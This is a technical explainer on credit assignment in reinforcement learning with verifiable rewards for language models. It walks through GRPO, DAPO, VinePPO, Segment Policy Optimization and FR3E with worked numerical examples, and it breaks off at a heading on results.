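# Credit assignment through intermediate feedback in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

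## What does a model learn when only its final answer is rewarded?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a result. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and collecting rewards, and the problem arises whenever the reward comes only after a long run of actions. If a chess program loses on move sixty, any of its sixty moves could have been the mistake. The same problem arises on a larger scale when language models learn to solve problems in mathematics and programming, because a solution may run to thousands of words and the usual training method checks only the final answer.

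A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and randomly picks one according to those probabilities. This rule for choosing the next token is called the policy, and training changes it. A rollout is a solution generated by the policy through to the end, starting from either the problem alone or a prefix, which is the problem plus a partial solution. Two rollouts of the same problem usually differ, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

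*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Until then, developers commonly scored each response with a second neural network, the reward model. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier, a program that checks the result. For a school arithmetic problem, the verifier extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer; for a programming problem, it can run the code against tests. The model receives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

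The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the company DeepSeek trained a model with rewards for a correct final answer and a required output format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. The model's pass@1, the chance that a single sampled solution is right, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is right.

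### From a marked answer to an update

For each token in a rollout, the trainer computes the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that token more probable given the preceding text. It multiplies this direction by a number, the token's credit, and adds up the results over all tokens to get the policy-gradient update. Positive credit makes the token more likely, negative credit makes it less likely, and zero credit contributes nothing to the update.

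A raw reward of 1 or 0 makes poor credit, since a right answer to an easy problem deserves less weight than a right answer to a hard one. The trainer therefore compares each reward with what it had reason to expect, and the difference is the advantage. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its expectation from a separate network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and takes their mean reward as the expectation:

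advantage = (reward of the solution − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that two of eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right solution has the advantage 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Every token of a solution receives its solution's number as credit, from the first word of the set-up to the last digit of the answer. (On the same eight samples, pass@1 comes to 0.25. Of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight, 15 contain no right solution, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.)

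Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update from one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a contrast, the average direction of the right solutions minus that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the group is evenly split. It is 0.433 for the group with two right answers and zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

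### Misplaced credit and silent groups

Giving every token the same credit punishes good steps in failed solutions and rewards bad steps in successful ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, measured how often this happens. They sampled solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, using a policy already trained with GRPO. A separate language model split the solutions into steps and judged each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. In the failed solutions, 51.5% of the steps were correct but received negative credit, and in the successful ones, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but received positive credit.

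These figures probably overstate the harm in failed solutions, because a correct step can be useless or start a dead end, and such a step deserves some negative credit. There is more direct evidence that failed solutions contain good beginnings. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) cut failed solutions to moderately hard problems partway through and let the policy continue from there. With a four-billion-parameter model, between 7% and 16% of the continuations reached the right answer, depending on where the cut fell. Outcome-only training, such as GRPO with credit set by the final answer alone, cannot exempt those beginnings from the penalty for a wrong answer.

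The other fault is that some problems provide no learning signal. If all eight solutions to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem uses computing time without contributing to the update. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the probability that a group of G solutions is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a problem solved half the time, 10% for one solved a quarter of the time and 66% for one solved one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of such groups at 44%.

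Uniform groups, in which every solution is right or every solution is wrong, are also common in real training runs. In a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight, Yu and colleagues found them in 58.8% of training steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. But a single problem rarely produces only uniform groups. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 problems across five runs, all of which earlier work had labelled unlearnable. Their groups were uniform 68% of the time, yet every problem produced at least one mixed group, with both right and wrong solutions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the extreme case, a training set containing only problems that a small model had solved in all of 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the remaining update came mostly from a penalty that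 many trainers add to keep the policy close to its starting point.

### Why training works all the same

Outcome-only training still works because the errors in credit have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out over many solutions.

Suppose the policy continues a prefix with step A half the time and step B half the time. Solutions through A reach the correct answer 60% of the time, and solutions through B 20% of the time. Any single solution through A may fail and receive negative credit. But the average reward through A is 0.4 higher, so over many solutions A becomes more likely and B less likely. This holds even if both averages are above the group mean, because the two probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot both rise.

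*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for whole solutions. Suppose sound reasoning ends in a right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. In large mixed groups, soundly reasoned solutions then have a positive average advantage and flawed ones a negative average advantage, both proportional to α − β. If half the solutions are sound, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the averages are +0.6 for sound solutions and −0.6 for flawed ones.

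The theorem depends on the gap between α and β, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail. Training reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to produce right answers just as it reinforces sound reasoning. In their own training run, nearly all answers to the easier training problems were right after 180 steps, but another language model judged that a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning. RLVR reliably raises pass@1, but the untrained model often catches up on pass@k at large k, which Wen and colleagues attribute to right answers reached through flawed reasoning. When they counted only correct answers whose reasoning also passed the judge, the trained model kept its lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to k = 1,024.

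Averaging takes many samples. With four solutions through A and four through B, B ties or beats A about one time in five, and the update then favours neither step or the wrong one. Separately sampled solutions also seldom share a long prefix, so even comparisons this clean are rare. In theory, longer solutions also make the update noisier. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives an upper limit on the variance of the outcome-only update that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Zhang's survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), reports that solutions range from about 500 tokens for easy problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. The limit grows sixtyfold over that range. If the variance grew as fast, training would need sixty times as many solutions for an equally steady update, but the actual variance may well stay below the limit.

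Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The result requires that the data cover the steps a better policy would take. They infer that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. However, the polynomial factors can be large. In their bound for learning from a fixed set of solutions, the extra error grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of solutions. Holding the error steady over ten times as many steps could therefore take up to a thousand times as many solutions. This is far better than exponential growth, but feedback on single steps could still save many samples.

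*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the noise in single updates largely averages out, leaving the direction of the most frequent successful patterns. If so, a model would learn rare but useful moves slowly or never.

### The value of a prefix and the credit of a step

Better credit needs a measure of how much each step helped. The value of a prefix is the probability that the current policy reaches a right answer from it. The value of the bare problem is therefore the policy's pass@1 on that problem. The credit that a step deserves is the change in value from its start to its end, a definition that Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, apply to segments of a solution. One of the six failed solutions in the example above might look like this:

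| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Finishes and states a wrong answer | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The three credits add up to −0.25, which is the final reward minus the value at the start, and also GRPO's advantage before the division by 0.433. GRPO gives the whole sum to every token, whereas credit by value splits it among the steps and here puts most of the blame on the minus sign. A reward that differs between the steps of one solution in this way is called a dense reward.

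The value of a mathematical step depends on the policy as much as on the mathematics. An elegant substitution has negative credit if the current policy cannot complete it, but it may earn positive credit later in training.

Many methods also use token entropy to find where the policy is uncertain. Token entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is calculated as −Σ p ln p over those tokens and measured in nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Entropy depends only on the probabilities before a token is sampled, so it stays at 0.06 even if the policy samples the 1% token.

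### Clipping and dynamic sampling

Sampling solutions takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the solutions, and large updates on that older data can severely degrade its performance. PPO and GRPO reduce this risk by clipping. They compute the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio leaves a fixed range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

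*DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this band restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with probability 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to correct answers, and the policy's entropy falls early in training. The paper's remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper edge to 1.28 and leaves the lower edge at 0.8. In one batch, this only raises the rare token's ceiling from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds. If the token hit the ceiling in ten successive batches, it would reach about 0.12 instead of 0.06. Clipping settings vary considerably in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a clipping parameter of 10 in its first stage of reinforcement learning, whereas the common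 band corresponds to 0.2.

The same team introduced dynamic sampling to deal with silent groups. The trainer drops every group that is all right or all wrong and keeps sampling problems until mixed groups fill the batch. Starting from plain GRPO at 30% on the 2024 AIME, the team added five changes in turn and reached 50%. Clip-higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it from 42% to 50%. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so we can't tell from these gains what either would do alone. Wen and colleagues also reached only about 44% when they ran the published recipe. Dynamic sampling has nonetheless remained in use, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on it. It fills each update with mixed groups, but the model learns nothing from the groups it drops, including those in which eight failed solutions went wrong at different points.

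### Where intermediate feedback can come from

A trainer can make a Monte Carlo estimate of a partial solution's value by sampling continuations and counting how many reach the correct answer. It can branch where the policy is uncertain, and use the branches for training as well as scoring. It can also train a critic to predict the value of a partial solution, or a process reward model to score steps. Or it can use signals the policy already produces, such as token entropy.

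## How can sampling show what a half-finished solution is worth?

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to have the policy finish it many times. The trainer cuts a solution at some point, gives the policy the problem and the text so far, and samples K continuations. The verifier checks each one, and the fraction that are correct is the Monte Carlo estimate. If three of four continuations are correct, the estimate is 0.75.

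A language model's state is the text so far, so the trainer can restart from any prefix as often as the computing budget allows. In most reinforcement learning, such restarts are impossible. For example, a robot that has dropped a cup cannot go back to the moment before and try again.

### From values to credit

Suppose the policy writes a wrong solution in six steps. The trainer samples four continuations from the problem alone and four from the end of each of the first five steps. The sixth step completes the solution, so the value at that point is the solution's reward, 0.

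| Prefix ends after | Right continuations | Value | Credit of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | |
| Step 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Step 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Step 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Step 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Step 6 | Finished, wrong | 0 | −0.25 |

Step 4 takes most of the blame, and steps 1 and 3 earn positive credit even though the solution failed.

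Again, the credits add up to the final reward minus the starting value, here −0.25. This always holds because each value in between is added as the end of one step and subtracted as the start of the next (a telescoping sum). It holds for estimates as well as true values, as long as both steps use the same estimate. An error in one of these values therefore moves credit between two neighbouring steps without changing the total. If the third right answer after step 3 was luck and the true value there was 0.5, the correct credit was 0 for step 3 and only −0.25 for step 4.

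The true value of a prefix is the average of the values that the policy might reach with its next step, weighted by how likely each is. This makes the sequence of values a martingale, and *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses that property to work out how much credit there is to distribute among a solution's steps. If we square the credit of each step, add up the squares and average the total over many solutions, we get V(1 − V), where V is the starting value. For a problem with a starting value of 0.25, that is about 0.19, whether the trainer cuts the solutions into six steps or sixty. Finer cuts spread this total over more steps, so the typical credit is smaller and harder to measure. Little credit is left to find once the value of a prefix is close to 0 or 1.

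### How many continuations are enough?

Each continuation is right with probability p, so an estimate from K of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / K)

With p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.25 for four continuations, as large as most of the non-zero credits in the table. It is 0.17 for nine continuations and 0.03 for 256. A credit is the difference between two estimates, so its error is √2 times as large. Detecting a change of 0.1 at two standard errors requires an error of 0.05 in the difference, which takes 200 continuations at each of the two prefixes. Measuring all six unfinished prefixes in the table that precisely would take up to 1,200 continuations for a single solution.

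Small samples often get the direction of a change in value wrong. *ForkGRPO* (2026) compared them with a reference of 32 continuations per prefix on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The direction agreed with the reference 74% of the time with two continuations, 84% with four, 92% with eight and 95% with sixteen. The smaller samples were apparently subsets of the same 32, which inflates the agreement, and the policies were diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. Yang and colleagues used a stricter reference of 256 continuations and an ordinary left-to-right model, Qwen3-4B-Base. When values were simple averages of sampled outcomes, 24.8% of the steps with a real effect of at least 0.05 in either direction received credit of the wrong sign.

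Very low values are also hard to estimate by sampling. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) models a solution as a chain of choices, each with one right branch and one from which the policy never recovers. If ten such choices remain and the policy gets each right half the time, the value is 1/1,024, and it takes about a thousand continuations to get one success. The number needed grows as the reciprocal of the value, even if the continuations start at the decisive choice. Real policies sometimes recover from their mistakes, so this is close to a worst case.

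Noise matters less in training than in measurement, because errors with no consistent direction largely cancel, as they do in outcome-only training. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) point out in *VinePPO* that credit from sampled values gives an update that is correct on average even with one continuation per prefix; more continuations only make the update less noisy.

### Step labels from continuations

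Researchers first used sampled continuations to make training data for models that judge solution steps. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human marking of steps with a "completer", a language model that finished each partial solution eight times. A soft label recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer, while a hard label marked the step as good if at least one did. A process reward model then learned to predict these labels. Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so some later methods look only for the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how these methods mark everything before that step as correct and everything after it as incorrect.

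These labels conflate whether a step is correct with whether the completer can reach the answer from there. A sound step scores low if the completer cannot finish the argument, and a wrong step scores high if the completer usually notices and repairs the mistake. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in such labels to this difference. Hard labels can make the problem worse. With eight continuations, a wrong step that leaves a 10% chance of success gets a good label 57% of the time, while a sound step that leaves a 5% chance gets a bad label 66% of the time. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), warns that correctness and value could even be unrelated.

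Soft labels keep more information than hard ones, but sampling again could give a different success rate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count, such as three successes in eight attempts, instead of taking 0.375 as the true rate.

The value depends on what the policy can do, which is acceptable for training that policy because the update is supposed to raise its chance of a right answer. But the estimates go out of date as the policy changes, and flawed reasoning that usually reaches the right answer still gets high values.

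### VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues first tested the critic that PPO normally uses to predict values. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems and sampled 256 continuations from each step to get a near-exact reference value. The critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.03 for estimates from nine continuations. The usual diagnostic did not reveal this problem, since the critics in their experiments explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values. The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while the sampling errors shrank. When the critic ranked five possible next steps from the same prefix, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of the training run.

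A critic can explain most of the variance and still fail to rank two continuations of the same prefix, probably because most of the variance is between easy and hard problems. Credit depends on the smaller difference between the continuations. Researchers still check critics against sampled continuations, for example in *TPPO* (2026).

With a sampling error of only 0.03, most prefixes must have values close to 0 or 1, because estimates from nine continuations would be off by about 0.14 on average if most values were near 0.5. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the value. In one example, the policy has to find the ratio a/b that makes (2 − 7i)(a + bi) purely imaginary. The value is 0.4 until the policy multiplies out the brackets, and then it jumps to 1.0. The solution still needs the remaining steps, but they get zero credit because the policy always completes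 it correctly from that point.

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with sampling and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. On MATH, a program splits each solution into steps at line breaks and punctuation, keeping formulas whole where it can. The policy samples nine continuations from each step boundary, and their average reward estimates the value of the partial solution up to that point. Every token in a step receives the change in value across that step as its credit. The trainer discards the continuations because it has no credit estimates for their individual steps. The name comes from the "vine" variant of an older algorithm, which also restarted from intermediate states.

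Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. They first fine-tuned both models on worked solutions, then trained them with each method, using the same number of sampled solutions for every method. The table shows pass@1 on the test problems, in percent.

| Model and test | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
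| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The comparison with PPO is the cleanest, since the two methods differ only in how they estimate values and the team had tuned the settings for PPO. VinePPO scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher than PPO, with larger gains on the harder MATH problems. Sampling more continuations per prefix also helped. The small model scored 19.9% on MATH with one continuation, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Even one continuation, which gives the noisiest estimates, did better than the trained critic, which reached 18.1%.

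Each training step took longer with VinePPO than with PPO, 380 seconds instead of 80 for the small model and 583 instead of 312 for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps, and on MATH it reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster with the small model and 1.51 times faster with the large one. The large model's speed-up is consistent with the step times, but the small model's is higher than expected, since a ninth as many steps at the average step times would give a speed-up of only about 1.9.

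Both models date from 2024, and their solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about current reasoning models. Yang and colleagues more recently trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Averaged over five benchmarks, GRPO scored 41.9%, DAPO 43.7% and VinePPO 44.6%, while DAPO with more compute reached 45.1%. VinePPO therefore led DAPO, a good outcome-only recipe, by only 0.9 points at DAPO's smaller compute budget, though VinePPO was a baseline for a competing method and may have had less tuning.

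### Segment Policy Optimization

VinePPO cuts at line breaks and punctuation, where the value often has not changed. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, proposed using the policy's token probabilities to choose the cuts instead. For short solutions, a version of their method, SPO, ends a segment after every fifth token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. The tokens in between are nearly certain, so the value can hardly change across them. This version then estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations. Within a segment, only the low-probability tokens receive credit, a rule that Guo and colleagues call a probability mask.

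SPO reached 56.7% on GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, while VinePPO reached 53.4% and sampled from more points. Ending a segment after every second low-probability token worked slightly better than ending one after every fifth, and ending one after every hundredth worked much worse.

However, most of SPO's lead over GRPO may come from the mask rather than from measuring values. Adding the mask to plain GRPO, with no continuations, raised its score from 45.7% to 53.6%. This matches VinePPO and closes 7.9 of the 11 points between GRPO and full SPO. Without the mask, SPO fell to 55.0%. On this small model and easy test, deciding which tokens to update mattered more than estimating what each segment was worth.

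For long solutions, discarding the continuations becomes too wasteful, so the second version of SPO trains on them. The policy generates six opening segments of equal length, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of the resulting 36 prefixes in six ways, giving 216 finished solutions. The value of a finished solution is its reward, and the value of any earlier segment is the average value of its six continuations, so values are calculated backward from the finished solutions. A segment's credit is its value minus the average for its group of siblings. For example, if four of a segment's six endings are right and its group averages 0.40, its credit is 0.67 − 0.40 = +0.27.

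Every segment with non-zero credit becomes training data. The tree estimates an opening segment's value from 36 finished solutions and a middle segment's from six, so it uses most of its samples where the outcome is usually still undecided. Because 216 solutions to one problem could dominate an update, the trainer spreads them over eight rounds of training.

Guo and colleagues tested the tree on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1. They used segments of 600 tokens and limited solutions to 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. On 500 MATH problems, the tree version scored 73.6% against GRPO's 62.0% with a 2,000-token limit, and 82.8% against 75.2% with a 4,000-token limit. With a 32,000-token limit, the tree version scored 84.8%, GRPO scored 84.0%, and the original model scored 83.8%. The tree version had mostly learned to reach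 answers within a tight limit, and it solved few problems that the original model could not solve with more tokens.

### Re-feeding a prefix and resuming it

Re-feeding a prefix only approximately restores the model's earlier state, although all of these methods assume that it does so exactly. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every token. Re-feeding the text recomputes those results in larger blocks, so the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. This changes the token probabilities very slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the change can lead the model to pick a different one, and the rest of the continuation then differs too.

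Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect at tokens where the model's top two choices were close. A token's credit was the share of correct continuations after it minus the share after the alternative. Matteson estimated each credit three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming from the stored results and once by re-feeding the text. The main test used four continuations for each choice. Among cases where at least one of the three estimates was non-zero, the two resumed estimates disagreed in sign (positive, zero or negative) in 15%, and the re-fed estimate disagreed with the first resumed one in 34%. Most of these disagreements were between zero and a non-zero value, and the average error was indistinguishable from zero.

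Much of the extra disagreement is probably sampling noise. With shared seeds, two passes produce the same tokens until a rounding difference changes one, and from then on the re-fed continuation is effectively a new random sample. A training run draws new samples anyway, so this should do VinePPO little harm.

Studies that single out individual tokens are at greater risk of error. Matteson selected the tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in either direction. Of the tokens selected in either of the two resumed passes, 84% were selected in both. For the re-fed pass and the first resumed pass, the figure was only 68%. The differences disappeared with software whose arithmetic does not depend on how it groups requests. The tests covered only GSM8K, one inference program and one type of GPU. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's exact state, a conflict of interest declared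 in the paper. Zhang recommends that researchers report whether they re-fed the text or resumed the exact state, and that they repeat identical branches to measure how much the estimates vary on their own.

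## How does branching from uncertain steps work, from first sample to update?

VinePPO restarts the policy at every step boundary, although most steps barely change the value, and doesn't train on the continuations. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing et al., 2025) introduced FR3E, which restarts the policy only at the few places where the solution might easily have gone differently, and trains on the continuations as well. It uses token entropy to pick these places.

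### The idea from Go-Explore

The "first return" in the title comes from Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for games and robot tasks in which rewards are rare. Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore by mixing in random moves throughout an attempt. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argued in *First return, then explore* (2020) that this fails in two ways. The algorithm can lose track of promising situations it has reached, which they call detachment. Its random moves can also prevent it from getting back to them, which they call derailment.

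Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with similar ones grouped together. It picks one, returns to it, explores from there with random moves, and adds any new situations to the archive. The first paper on the algorithm, *Go-Explore* (2019), already separated returning from exploring, with no random exploration until the return is complete. In a simulator, the return can be instant because the program can save and restore the game's state.

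On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, while the best earlier algorithm had scored 11,618. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, PPO collected no reward in a billion frames, whereas Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. These results needed a second phase of training, because exploring from restored states produces successful sequences of moves rather than a policy. In that phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to repeat the successes under random disturbances.

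The idea carries over easily to language models because a model can return to an earlier state by re-reading a prefix. Like Go-Explore, FR3E returns first and then explores, but it changes most of the rest. Go-Explore explores with random actions, but random tokens would produce gibberish, so FR3E samples its continuations from the policy. It also trains directly on those continuations and needs no second phase. But Zheng and colleagues describe no archive. If the policy samples a rare good beginning in one training step, the method doesn't save it for the next, so FR3E addresses derailment within a solution but not detachment during training.

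### From a base solution to its forks

The trainer first samples several solutions to each problem and, as in dynamic sampling, drops the problem if they are all correct or all wrong. For each remaining problem, the policy generates a base solution, and the trainer computes the token entropy at every position.

The trainer then cuts the solution at the K positions with the highest entropy in the whole solution, which gives K + 1 blocks. The state S_j consists of the problem and the first j blocks, so S_0 is the problem alone. The policy samples M continuations from each cut, and V(S_j) is the fraction that are correct, the same Monte Carlo estimate that VinePPO uses.

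Choosing the top K always yields K forks, even if the policy was nearly certain throughout. *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by branching wherever the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. The forks can also bunch together, because the most uncertain tokens tend to cluster in narrow stretches (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026, *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*). If two forks are a few words apart, their true values will often be almost equal, and most of the measured difference between them will be sampling noise. That matters for FR3E because its next step uses this difference.

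### The scaling factor

Each continuation gets an advantage relative to its siblings, r − V(S_j), where r is its reward of 1 or 0. Zheng and colleagues then multiply this advantage by a factor that depends on how the value changed since the previous fork:

α_j = exp(−(V(S_j) − V(S_{j−1})))

The factor is below 1 if the value rose, above 1 if it fell, and exactly 1 if it stayed the same. Here is an invented example with three forks and four continuations at each:

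| State | Right continuations | Value | Factor | Credit of a right branch | Credit of a wrong branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_0 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | | | |
| S_1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.607 | +0.152 | −0.455 |
| S_2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1.649 | +1.237 | −0.412 |
| S_3 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 1.284 | | 0 |

At S_1 the value has risen from 0.25 to 0.75, so the factor is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. It changes the advantage of a right branch from 0.25 to 0.152 and that of a wrong branch from −0.75 to −0.455. At S_2 the value has fallen back to 0.25, so the factor is exp(0.5), or about 1.65. It changes the advantage of a right branch from 0.75 to 1.237 and that of a wrong branch from −0.25 to −0.412. The two forks would carry equal weight in the update without the factor, since the average size of the credits would be 0.375 at both. The factor gives the fork after the fall 2.7 times as much weight as the fork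 after the rise.

Zheng and colleagues want the policy to learn less from a stretch that is already going well, so that it does not settle too early on one way of solving the problem. They want a stronger signal where progress has stalled or reversed, to push the policy past the obstacle.

It is less clear that the formula achieves this. The paper describes the damping as reducing the influence of successful paths, but the factor applies equally to failures. At S_1 it reduces the reward for a right branch by about 0.1 and the penalty for a wrong one by about 0.3. The amplification also has no effect at S_3, where the obstacle is greatest. Every continuation there fails, so every advantage is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 1.284. The initial filter removes problems on which all the sampled solutions agree, but a problem that passes it can still have forks like this one.

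The factor also gives no credit to the step that made the progress. In the example, the first block raised the chance of a right answer by 0.5. VinePPO would give every token in that block a credit of +0.5, but in FR3E the increase only shrinks the credits of the text that follows. The block gets no indirect credit either. The credits of siblings always add up to zero (at S_1, three times 0.152 minus 0.455), so they would cancel out even if the trainer applied them to the shared prefix. The policy can learn to take a good step only from continuations that start before it, some of which take the step and some of which don't. FR3E therefore runs many small GRPO comparisons inside one solution, with weights that depend on the change in value.

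The weights have little effect when the value changes little between forks. A change of 0.1 in either direction gives a factor of 0.90 or 1.11, but sampling noise can easily produce a larger change. With four continuations per fork and a true value of 0.5 at both forks, the factor should be 1, but the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.35. An error of that size would make the factor 0.70 or 1.42. Such errors do limited harm because the factor is always positive and all siblings share it. They can make a fork count for too much or too little, but they cannot turn a reward into a penalty.

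### The update

The last step is an ordinary clipped update. Zheng and colleagues use clip-higher, with the probability ratio clipped to between 0.78 and 1.28, and average the loss over all tokens in the batch, so a long continuation counts for more than a short one.

They also prove that the scaled advantages average exactly zero over the batch if all continuations from a fork have the same length, but they acknowledge that real lengths vary. For example, if the three right continuations at S_1 have 1,000 tokens each and the wrong one has 2,000, the average over tokens is (3,000 × 0.152 − 2,000 × 0.455) ÷ 5,000, or about −0.09.

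They conclude that the update remains approximately unbiased, which seems too strong. The proof works because the advantages cancel at each fork, so it would hold for any other factor, including one that amplified learning after progress. A zero average keeps the update from raising or lowering the probabilities of all the sampled tokens together, but it is no reason to prefer this weighting of the forks to another.

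### Gaps in the description

Several ambiguous details affect what the method learns, including whether the base solution has to be correct. In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues write that FR3E looks for uncertain tokens in correctly completed solutions, but the method section sets no such condition. Go-Explore prioritises promising states, which would favour correct solutions. But Yeo and colleagues found that failed solutions often contain usable beginnings, and branching from steps in a failed solution could show where it went wrong.

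The choice of base solutions also changes the scaling factor's overall effect. Multiplying the factors of all the forks in a solution cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(V(S_0) − V(S_K)). For a problem with a starting value of 0.25, this product is about 0.47 if the last fork has a value near 1, and about 1.28 if it has a value near 0. The last fork will usually have a high value in a correct solution, while in a failed one it can be near 0. With only correct base solutions, the factor would therefore mostly damp learning, and the amplification that Zheng and colleagues describe would be the exception.

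It is also unclear whether the policy keeps the uncertain token or chooses again. Each block ends with the uncertain token in the formula for the blocks, so every continuation keeps the base solution's choice. But the accompanying text describes a prefix that stops just before that token, which means each continuation chooses that token again.

Cutting the base solution before the uncertain token serves the method's purpose much better than cutting after it. In the earlier example, steps A and B are equally likely and lead to a right answer 60% and 20% of the time. Suppose the base solution took B. If the cut comes before the choice, the prefix has a value of 0.4. Continuations through A then have an average advantage of +0.2 and those through B −0.2, so the policy learns to prefer A. If the cut comes after the choice, every continuation goes through B. The policy may learn to continue better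 from B, but this fork provides no evidence that A was better.

Even the definition of uncertainty varies. Zheng and colleagues' procedure ranks positions by entropy, but earlier in the paper they describe forks as places where the token's log-probability dips. The two measures disagree when the policy samples an unlikely token at a position where another token had nearly all the probability. Segment Policy Optimization cuts at such tokens, whereas an entropy ranking would place them low.

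Zheng and colleagues give no values for K or M and do not explain where V(S_0) comes from, which is needed to compute the first fork's factor. The solutions sampled for the filter would provide it. Zheng and colleagues report 16 rollouts per problem. If that number covers all the continuations, four forks would get four continuations each, and the value estimates would be as rough as in the example above.

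### Results on Qwen2.5 models

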